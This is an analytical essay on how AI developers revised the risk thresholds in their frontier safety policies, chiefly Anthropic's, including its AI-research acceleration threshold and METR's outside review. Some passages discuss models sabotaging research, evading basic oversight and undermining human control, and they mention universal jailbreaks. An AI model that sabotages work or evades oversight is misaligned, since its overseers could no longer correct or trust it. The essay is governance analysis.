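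Anthropic explained that its concern about weapons was many people using a model without its safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets round the safeguards on almost any question) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model in any case. The argument is reasonable, though Anthropic cited no new discovery about insiders. The change made the threshold's requirements easier to meet just before they applied to the company.

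### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a table. For each threshold, the table lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry ought to do.

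There can be a large gap between what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the industry. If a model could help produce novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections like those of ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. For the industry, it recommends making even well-funded and well-staffed attackers unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the model. Meeting that standard would probably require Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic says it will strive to advance these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

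Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy was never unconditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors did not keep up, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and adds more if competitors do so too, or if it has a clear lead.

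Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers, along with cyber operations, which had been under assessment but had no formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals in the new policy, though they suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such risks unlikely to be catastrophic.

Anthropic also added a threshold that is closer to being about alignment than any of the others. A model meets it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge, so that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model can meet the threshold even if it has no inclination to sabotage anything. Anthropic called the threshold "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" in version 3.0 and had renamed it "misaligned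 AI systems in high-stakes settings" by version 3.4, while keeping the definition.

This threshold is probably quite sensitive to the *opportunity* to do harm. "Plausible" is a low bar, and Anthropic says that the models most likely to meet it soon are those already working inside AI companies. But crossing the threshold adds little to what Anthropic would already be doing. The company plans to respond by describing its models' abilities, their tendencies and its monitoring in its Risk Reports, which it has promised to publish every three to six months anyway. Anthropic calls for a strong argument that the models will not commit such sabotage only in its recommendation for the industry. It expects to be able to meet that recommendation itself, but does not guarantee it.

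The new name is also slightly misleading, because a perfectly trustworthy model with enough access would meet a threshold whose name describes the model as misaligned. Meeting the threshold therefore doesn't defeat the claim that a model is aligned.

### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

It can be hard to tell whether a revision weakens a trigger, as with Anthropic's change to the novel-weapons threshold in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026. Under version 3.0, a model met this threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The weapons had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

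Under the new wording, which version 3.4 retains, the model has to "functionally substitute" for the rare human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With no AI better than the models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new model meets the threshold if the team could use it in place of that specialist and get all the way from designing the agent to spreading it. The damage now only has to be "comparable to or worse than" that of COVID-19.

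So the trigger became narrower in one respect and broader in another. A model that lets a team with its own specialist finish in half the time gives significant help, but it would no longer count because it hasn't replaced the specialist. A model that can do everything the specialist does except turn the agent into a form that spreads would also fall short now, because the definition requires the whole path. The trigger does now cover a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, which it did not before.

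The threshold also became clearer. "Significantly" could mean almost anything, whereas the new definition specifies the team, its resources, and what it would otherwise have had to do. An assessor could recruit people who fit the description and give them harmless versions of each step. Nobody can responsibly run the whole path with a real agent, so some of the evidence will always be indirect.

Within weeks Anthropic had to apply the new wording. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's August Risk Report also says that its models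 may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic again found, with some uncertainty, that the later Mythos 5.1 fell short of "functionally replacing rare expert talent".

The old wording would have made a finding of "not met" much harder to defend. "Significant uplift" is close to "significantly help", so the argument would have had to rest almost entirely on how bad the weapons could get. Still, it goes a little too far to conclude that the models had met the old threshold, because it also required weapons far worse than COVID-19, and a model could give a team a great deal of help without making such weapons possible.

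The new finding also has weaknesses. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 from outside, notes that the finding depends heavily on manual evaluations. The most recent automated test it identifies for this threshold dates from 28 May 2026, two days after the rewording. Tests by human experts are probably better suited to a question about replacing human experts, but they are slow and hard for others to repeat.

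It is unclear how much this mattered for safety. On reaching the threshold, Anthropic planned mainly to extend protections it already had. The news aggregator gentic.news reports that for Mythos 5, Anthropic put protective measures in place for both of its weapons thresholds, although it judged only the lower one met. If so, the declaration had less effect on safeguards than the policy's wording suggests. However, The Next Web reports that Anthropic also loosened the biology safeguards on a public model during the year. Well-resourced misusers are a particular concern because, Anthropic warns, sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

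### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Under the first version, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the model rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. The 2025 version kept only the high and critical levels. A model at the high level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the critical level needs them during development as well. Dropping the two lower levels made it clearer when OpenAI has to act, but outsiders could no longer learn from a published "medium" rating that a model was approaching "high".

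A less noticeable change concerned biology. In 2023, a model was rated high if it enabled an expert to develop a novel biological threat. In 2025, the high level covered helping novices make known threats, while helping experts develop novel ones counted only at the critical level, and only if the threat was highly dangerous. This narrowed the high level, which was the next threshold to be reached.

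OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and said it would handle it through its other rules. It had rated several models medium for persuasion and none high, so it wasn't escaping a threshold it had already reached. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, covering models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Within five months, the two companies had looked at similar models and reached opposite conclusions about whether this belonged among severe risks.

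The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. With the clause in Anthropic's second version, all three companies had by then made their promises partly conditional on one another.

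All three companies also gave self-replication less weight as a trigger. Anthropic demoted it in October 2024, Google DeepMind dropped its autonomy level in February 2025, and OpenAI moved it in April 2025 to a list of abilities to study rather than act on. The companies read each other's policies and have similar incentives, so their agreement is not three separate pieces of evidence that the trigger was badly set, although each may have found this independently.

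Google DeepMind replaced its autonomy level with two levels for "instrumental reasoning", which are the nearest thing in its framework to a trigger for misalignment. A model reaches the first level if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further measures, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reaches the second if the company can't rule this out even when automated monitors read the model's written reasoning. The September 2025 version of the framework kept these levels as an exploratory approach and extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach the most advanced levels for AI research.

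"Cannot rule out" is a demanding standard for a developer because it makes doubt count towards tripping the threshold, much as Anthropic's affirmative case does. The vague parts are "significantly undermining" and how much evidence it takes to rule something out. Like Anthropic's sabotage threshold, these levels depend on what a model could do, so a loyal model can reach them, and a disloyal model may not if it isn't capable enough.

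| Date | Developer | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | Self-replication brings in stricter safeguards | "Checkpoint": more tests, faster preparation | Weaker consequence |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | Tests fixed in advance; sixfold margin | Affirmative case; informal estimates | Vaguer, but stricter burden of proof |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind | Autonomy level | Two instrumental reasoning levels | Closer to misalignment, but vaguer |
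| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | Next level's evaluations defined ahead of time | Thresholds reconsidered at each upgrade | Vaguer |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | No threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Threshold added | Stricter |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Four levels of risk | High and critical only | Clearer, with less early warning |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Novel biological threats by experts rate high | They count only at critical | Narrower |
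| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion included | Persuasion removed | Narrower |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard excludes a few insiders | It excludes many more | Same trigger, cheaper consequence |
| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind | No level for manipulation | Level added | Stricter |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | No deployment without adequate safeguards | Company plans, plus recommendations to industry | Weaker consequence |
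| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | No sabotage threshold | Threshold added | Stricter trigger, light consequence |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | "Significantly help"; far worse than COVID-19 | "Functionally substitute"; comparable to COVID-19 | Clearer; narrower on help, stricter on damage |

Even before Anthropic's rewrite, these policies fell well short of what other dangerous industries expect. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies lacked a stated capability threshold for pausing development.

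The study graded documents, not conduct, so a low score of this sort doesn't mean that a company's models are dangerous. But the score is informative about triggers, because if a policy names no ability that would make the company pause, nobody can catch the company evading such a threshold.

### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the 2026 rewrite. One is that its thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its example is biology, where its models began to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were ambiguous too. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

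Anthropic had hoped that when a threshold was crossed, it could take clear evidence to governments and other companies and ask them to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case. This convincingly explains why the thresholds failed to persuade others, but it is less convincing as a reason to promise less. A company that finds its threshold ambiguous can define it better, as Anthropic tried to do for novel weapons three months later, or commit to treating an unclear result as a positive one, which Anthropic says it had been doing.

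The other reason carries more of the weight. Anthropic says that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Some of the safeguards it had expected to need at higher levels may also be beyond any one company. RAND describes its top security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Meanwhile, governments had moved slowly. Anthropic adds that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, and that it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. (That would have been a textbook case of gaming, and it is to the company's credit that it mentions the option.)

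Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts that its biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause, and that the old policy could easily give the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. He defends the new version by pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said in the text that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

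One argument for the rewrite, as Williams and Freund summarise it, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, since the declaration would have brought enormous costs or even a pause. With milder consequences, the company should be more willing to report honestly. In November 2026 Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. This is suggestive, but one declaration can't show that the company would have kept quiet under the old rules. If the argument is right, its supporters must also admit roughly what a sceptic would have said in 2023, that developers can't be relied on to apply their own triggers when the consequences for them are severe.

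Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, disliked the update at first but then warmed to it. They see three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept the promise to pause and honoured it, falling behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They also value the new Risk Reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally and give its reasons for going ahead.

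They still have serious reservations. Without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and admitting this in a report that justifies the release won't cause as much alarm as a pause would have. They consider this a smaller loss than others do because they always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also worry that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks will weaken their commitments in the same way without publishing the reports. And Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

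Williams and Freund's most telling objection is that Anthropic could have promised more without slowing itself down much. It might have committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve any model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could do either even if no competitor did the same. The collective action problem is real, as Williams and Freund agree, but it explains only why Anthropic gave up commitments that would slow it down.

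Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, objects more to the habit of revising thresholds than to any particular revision. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he says he takes such policies seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, he would expect the company to modify the threshold or get around it some other way. He would also expect the company to act as though an obviously dangerous model had crossed the threshold, even if it technically fell short. To him, Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about what to release have looked good so far.

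A company that treats its thresholds this way is asking people to trust its judgment, when they were supposed to be able to check the thresholds without trusting the company. Mowshowitz wants developers to honour a threshold even when they are convinced that the case shouldn't count, because a company hurrying to release a model will always find reasons why it shouldn't. Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes be able to relax a rule, since otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one, but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is, especially when a decision is pending. On the novel-weapons threshold, Mowshowitz thinks that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

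### Telling correction from gaming

Outsiders can't see why a company changed a threshold, so an assessor has to work from what the company did, starting with when it did it. A revision deserves more suspicion if it comes when a model is about to meet the old condition, or when the company is about to face the consequences of having met it. Anthropic changed the insider rule days before the rule took effect. It dropped its promise to define the next level's evaluations two months before the definitions were due. It introduced the new wording on novel weapons weeks before a model for which it found the judgment much less clear, even under that wording. By contrast, when OpenAI dropped persuasion, no model had reached the level that would have required the company to act.

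Timing is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because people often discover a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it. Anthropic may have realised that the insider rule was impractical only when its engineers were building the defences. An assessor would also want to know when someone first proposed the change and what results the company had seen by then, but published policies give only the date a new version took effect.

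If a company corrects its thresholds only by loosening them, it is probably doing something other than fixing errors. Anthropic has made changes in both directions. It added thresholds in 2025 and 2026, and it lowered the amount of damage that a novel weapon has to do to count. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to demand outside review of its Risk Reports, which the trust had not used as of August. In July it required itself to disclose when it redacts those reports. The same update replaced a promise to give fully unredacted copies to all staff with regular clearance with a promise to give them to at least 200 employees.

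It is better to judge revisions by whether they made any current model cross a threshold, or brought one closer to crossing, than to count the changes in each direction. A new threshold does not constrain a developer today if no model will reach it for years, or if it requires only a description in a report. By that standard, the clearest changes mostly favour the developer. The best example of a change in the other direction is the lower bar for damage in the novel-weapons threshold.

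Anthropic does well at publishing its old wording. It keeps every version of the policy online, with a changelog. It has also set up an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for safety goals it has completed or meaningfully modified, so that readers can compare each original goal with the result. It is less consistent about marked-up comparisons, which its list of versions includes for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but readers most need help finding what was removed when the policy has been rewritten.

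Anthropic's reasons vary in quality. It defended the insider rule with an argument that a critic could examine and dispute. In the changelog, it says only that the new wording of the novel-weapons threshold tracks the threat better, although its *Risk Report* (2026) devotes a section to the change. It gave no reason in the policy for removing nuclear and radiological weapons.

After changing a threshold, a developer can keep reporting for a while whether its models would have met the old one. This would help most, and it takes little effort. If the models would have met the old threshold, the developer can explain why it thinks the old condition was wrong. A company could still game its thresholds, but the change of wording wouldn't hide a result. Anthropic came fairly close in 2026, when it wrote that its models may give significant uplift and do not meet the new threshold. A reader who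 knows the old wording can compare it with that statement and learn much more than from "threshold not met" alone.

This evidence doesn't settle what Anthropic intended when it rewrote the novel-weapons threshold. The timing looks bad and the substance of the change is mixed, but the old text is public and the company itself disclosed the most awkward fact. Anthropic may have been honestly trying to describe the danger better, or it may have expected problems with the old definition and preferred one it could accept. An assessor doesn't have to decide which, because the effect is the same either way. A model that gives attackers a lot of help without replacing an expert could have crossed the old threshold but can't cross the new one.

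## How did Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research come to be met?

Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has included a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Such a model could help build a better one, and so on, perhaps faster than anyone could check them. This threshold is also more closely related to alignment than the weapons thresholds are, because a model that does much of a company's research has many chances to interfere with that research. Anthropic rewrote the threshold four times in under two years and announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold.

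### Five wordings

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model met the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company, or if it could bring about a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling. Effective scaling means the growth of computing power, adjusted for better methods. If a model met the threshold, Anthropic would have to apply at least its ASL-3 security standard, and it expected to need a strong argument about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals.

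The 2024 policy also had an early test that was easy to run. Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached the threshold by showing that it couldn't yet do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting 2 to 8 hours. Such a test gives a warning well before the danger arrives, and outsiders can run a similar one on any released model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the two conditions into separate thresholds. Automating an entry-level researcher required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Dramatic acceleration required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states.

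On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the lower threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to establish with confidence and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. To its credit, it also published a sabotage risk report on the model that covered much of what the threshold would have required. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the lower threshold and kept only the one for dramatic acceleration.

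Under version 3.0, a model met the remaining threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either doubling the rate at which models improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled on the first. It also added that models would meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic said on its website that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the changelog refers to "some substantive changes" to this threshold, which Anthropic says bring the threshold closer to what it had intended.

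Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, added a further comparison.

| Version | What meets the threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (2.0) | Automating an entry-level researcher, or dramatic acceleration | |
| March 2025 (2.1) | The same, as two thresholds | Heavier safeguards for acceleration |
| February 2026 (3.0) | Compressing two years of progress into one | Lower threshold gone |
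| April 2026 (3.1) | Replacing all research staff, or twice the progress expected without AI | Clearer, on the more demanding reading |
| July 2026 (3.4) | The same, but also twice the fastest earlier rate | Harder to meet |

### What the July wording asks for

Since July, the argument has been about acceleration rather than replacing the staff. Anthropic counts acceleration as dramatic if it can "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in models' overall capabilities, measured against two baselines. One is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.

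It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Finally, the trend has to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. (In April it was enough that the trend "could" do so.)

"Double the rate" means two years' progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so the effective scale of the models grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Because growth compounds, two such years give

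$$9\times 9=81,$$

and the company would have to achieve an 81-fold increase in one year, rather than an 18-fold one.

That takes a great deal of help. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years' worth. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the speed-up needed in algorithms at roughly two to three times and then asks how much faster the researchers would have to work to produce it. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where their labour $L$ and that computing power $C$ matter equally,

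$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress}\propto\sqrt{L\,C}.$$

If $C$ stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times at first, rising to perhaps ten as researchers use up the easiest ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds them up about twelvefold, which is close to that range, though Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

On these assumptions, the reading of version 3.0 that Anthropic chose in April requires researchers to be perhaps ten times as productive, while the one it rejected required only a doubling. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports 8 times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if the true gain was much smaller, it might well have met the lower threshold by then.

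The baseline that Anthropic added in July excludes cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown in research. Suppose AI research is getting harder, and Anthropic's progress this year would fall to half its former best rate without AI tools but stays level with them. That meets the April wording, because progress is double what it would have been without AI, but it fails the July wording, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to catch the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which each improvement speeds up the next. If AI is only offsetting a slowdown, there may be good reason to expect the existing trend to continue.

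That is a sensible way to watch for runaway progress. It is less useful to someone worried about sabotage, because in this example half of the company's progress already depends on its models, even if the overall rate looks steady.

Outsiders can check little of this definition. They can test each released model and plot the scores over time. This gives a rough and somewhat late estimate of the rate of progress, but it leaves out unreleased models. They could count three generations if the policy defined a generation. Nobody, including Anthropic, can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Outsiders also can't check what the company "expects" unless it publishes a forecast.

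But some of the loose wording makes the threshold easier to meet. "Expect" lets Anthropic act before the evidence is complete, and "plausible" means it doesn't have to prove that AI caused the acceleration. The three-generation rule prevents it from using one brief spurt as the baseline. A developer that resolved every doubt against itself would declare this threshold met quite early.

### What Anthropic reported in February and August

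Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff about how they used Opus 4.6.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were badly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but its conclusion did not change.

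METR's more serious criticism was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but its reasons came from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in the fields that mattered, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. In the language of safety cases, METR had sustained a defeater against Anthropic's evidence but still believed the claim. It recommended a larger survey with finer-grained answers and asked for other evidence that would give earlier warning.

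By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products, as The Next Web reports, and the company's models already scored so well on its clearest tests that the tests no longer registered improvements. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August Risk Report described signs that models' ability to automate research was accelerating. The Risk Report also raised the estimated risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. On the threshold, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

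Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

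METR was right about that. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public version would not have known that the company was so close. The public statement is also hard to reconcile with the word "expect". A company that estimates its acceleration at just under two, and sees it increasing, would ordinarily expect to pass two before long. Anthropic's suspicion that the estimate was too high partly explains why it did not declare the threshold met, but only readers of the private version could assess that explanation.

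### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then examined the acceleration itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team also saw staff surveys and results for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

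The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

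Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the finding extends to messier work. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

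Even if these central figures are exactly right, they don't settle whether Anthropic had met its threshold. Call the earlier rate 1 and the current rate 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then without it Anthropic would have progressed at

$$1.9-0.8\times0.9=1.18,$$

and its actual progress is only about 1.6 times that. By this calculation, it falls well short of double the rate expected without AI.

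But the result depends on how fast Anthropic's research would have progressed without AI. If research was getting harder and the rate without AI would have dropped to 0.95, progress had exactly doubled. The comparison with the fastest earlier rate is also uncertain. AI was probably giving some help towards the end of METR's earlier period, in which case the rate without it was lower than 1 and the acceleration was greater than it looks. If there was an even faster period before March 2024, the acceleration was smaller than it looks.

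Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, describes the threshold as a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it. The threshold contains a number but is still ambiguous, because someone who also required the other baseline could use the same evidence to deny that Anthropic has crossed it.

The public cannot examine most of the evidence that would help resolve this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including, according to Cotra, its reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it included a table showing which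 important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason is credible, since details of how a company doubled its pace would be valuable to its competitors. Unfortunately, the best evidence for this threshold will tend to be valuable to competitors whenever someone assesses it. Publishing everything would not have settled the matter. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

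On the same day, 5 November, METR published its assessment of the August Risk Report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold. "Plausible" is weaker than "probable", and METR did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a clear result. But an outside assessor with unusually good access had found that the threshold might have been met almost four months before Anthropic announced it.

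### The announcement

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. In a version of its prospectus from early November, which Cotra quotes, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in the system card (the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests) that the model had not met the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended prospectus, it announced that it had determined, based on the progress it expected, that the threshold was met.

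The last two statements can both be true. The system card is about one model, while the acceleration test is about the pace of Anthropic's progress as a whole, which depends on all the models its researchers use. The test also covers progress that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic could consistently believe that Mythos 5.2 had not doubled the company's pace of progress and that this pace would soon be double the old rate.

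METR's findings gave some grounds for that forecast. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement). METR's report came out between the two versions of the prospectus and may have influenced the decision, but the dates alone can't show that it did.

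Anthropic announced the result in a prospectus. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of a prospectus, and a voluntary safety policy doesn't create the same liability. Anthropic therefore had a reason to report the result in November that it didn't have in August, so the announcement is weaker evidence of how it would behave when it isn't selling shares.

### What the determination requires

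Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Once it is met, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, and assess its models' alignment systematically. It also plans to make its internal teams better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. It had already launched the security projects by April.

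Anthropic recommends far more for the industry as a whole. It says a developer at this threshold should make a convincing argument that even state-backed attackers could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, that its own employees, including the chief executive, could not misuse them, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic itself has to delay for such an argument only if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level has good safety measures, which it must then match. Neither condition is met in an ordinary race with a competitor whose safety measures are doubtful.

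The most important practical consequence is that a Risk Report must undergo outside review if it covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". The policy's summary of Anthropic's plans for this threshold mentions only the first condition, but both appear in the commitments elsewhere in the policy, and a footnote says the summary adds nothing to those commitments.

People inside Anthropic's governance judge both conditions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI-research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with its conclusions. Any of the chief executive, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, can make that judgment. (The Trust can also request a review when neither condition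 holds.) At least 200 employees see the full report and could object if they thought the judgment was wrong.

METR's experience suggests that the second condition would be easy to satisfy. If Anthropic's next Risk Report relies on the evidence that the company made METR remove, outsiders would find the report's conclusions very hard to assess.

The first condition is that a *model* has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic's determination concerned the company's expected progress, and its newest model had officially not met the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could be past the threshold but have no highly capable models, so no review would be required. This would defeat the purpose of the rule, and the policy describes the threshold as intended to reflect the definition of highly capable models, so Anthropic may well not read it that way. Anthropic could remove the doubt with one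 sentence stating that the next Risk Report falls under the rule.

Anthropic has already voluntarily let METR review this part of two reports, but a compulsory review would still make a difference. Anthropic would have to show outside reviewers every section of the report, redacted only where the law or the company's legal rights require it. The reviewers could not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they would publish their findings, including whether they thought the redactions were reasonable. But these requirements apply to a Risk Report, not to the determination itself. The next report was due between November 2026 and February 2027.

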